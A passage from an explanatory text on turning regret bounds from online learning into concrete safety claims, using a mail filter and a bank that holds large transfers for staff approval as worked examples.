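Safety also depends on the mentor, because the learner is at best nearly as safe as he is. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such a system. Even with one feature, a filter that handles a million messages would send him about 32,000 of them, and each would have to wait for his answer.

### What a fuller claim would state

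An operator who wants to turn a regret bound into a claim about safety has to fill in what the bound leaves out. Take a mail filter that chooses among 1,000 classifiers. The operator might state that, over the next million messages, expected harm will be at most about $131,000 above the harm under the best fixed classifier, provided that

- no single message can do more than $5 of harm,
- senders can make only the changes on a given list, and
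- every label arrives within 99 rounds.

The figure is the bound of 2,600 multiplied by ten for the late labels, then by $5 to convert it to money. It ignores the constant and assumes that somebody has proved the bound for harm, since the published guarantee for Improper-Hedge covers the number of mistakes, not the harm they do. The operator would also have to report how much harm the best fixed classifier would do. If that is $40,000, the expected total harm is up to $171,000, or about 17 cents per message.

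The limit doubles if the largest harm is $10 instead of $5, or if labels take four times as long. But if senders can make a change that isn't on the list, the limit no longer holds, and the operator has no new figure to replace it. The limit also grows with the number of messages. Over a billion messages, the same calculation allows $4.2 million of excess harm, although the amount per message is much lower.

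Of these quantities, the largest single harm is often the easiest to reduce. A bank can hold every transfer above $10,000 until a staff member approves it, so that it asks for help based on the stakes rather than on how familiar the transfer looks. If the bank lowers the threshold to $5,000, it halves the limit on excess harm from the transfers it handles automatically. To halve the limit per transfer by learning alone, it would need four times as many transfers.
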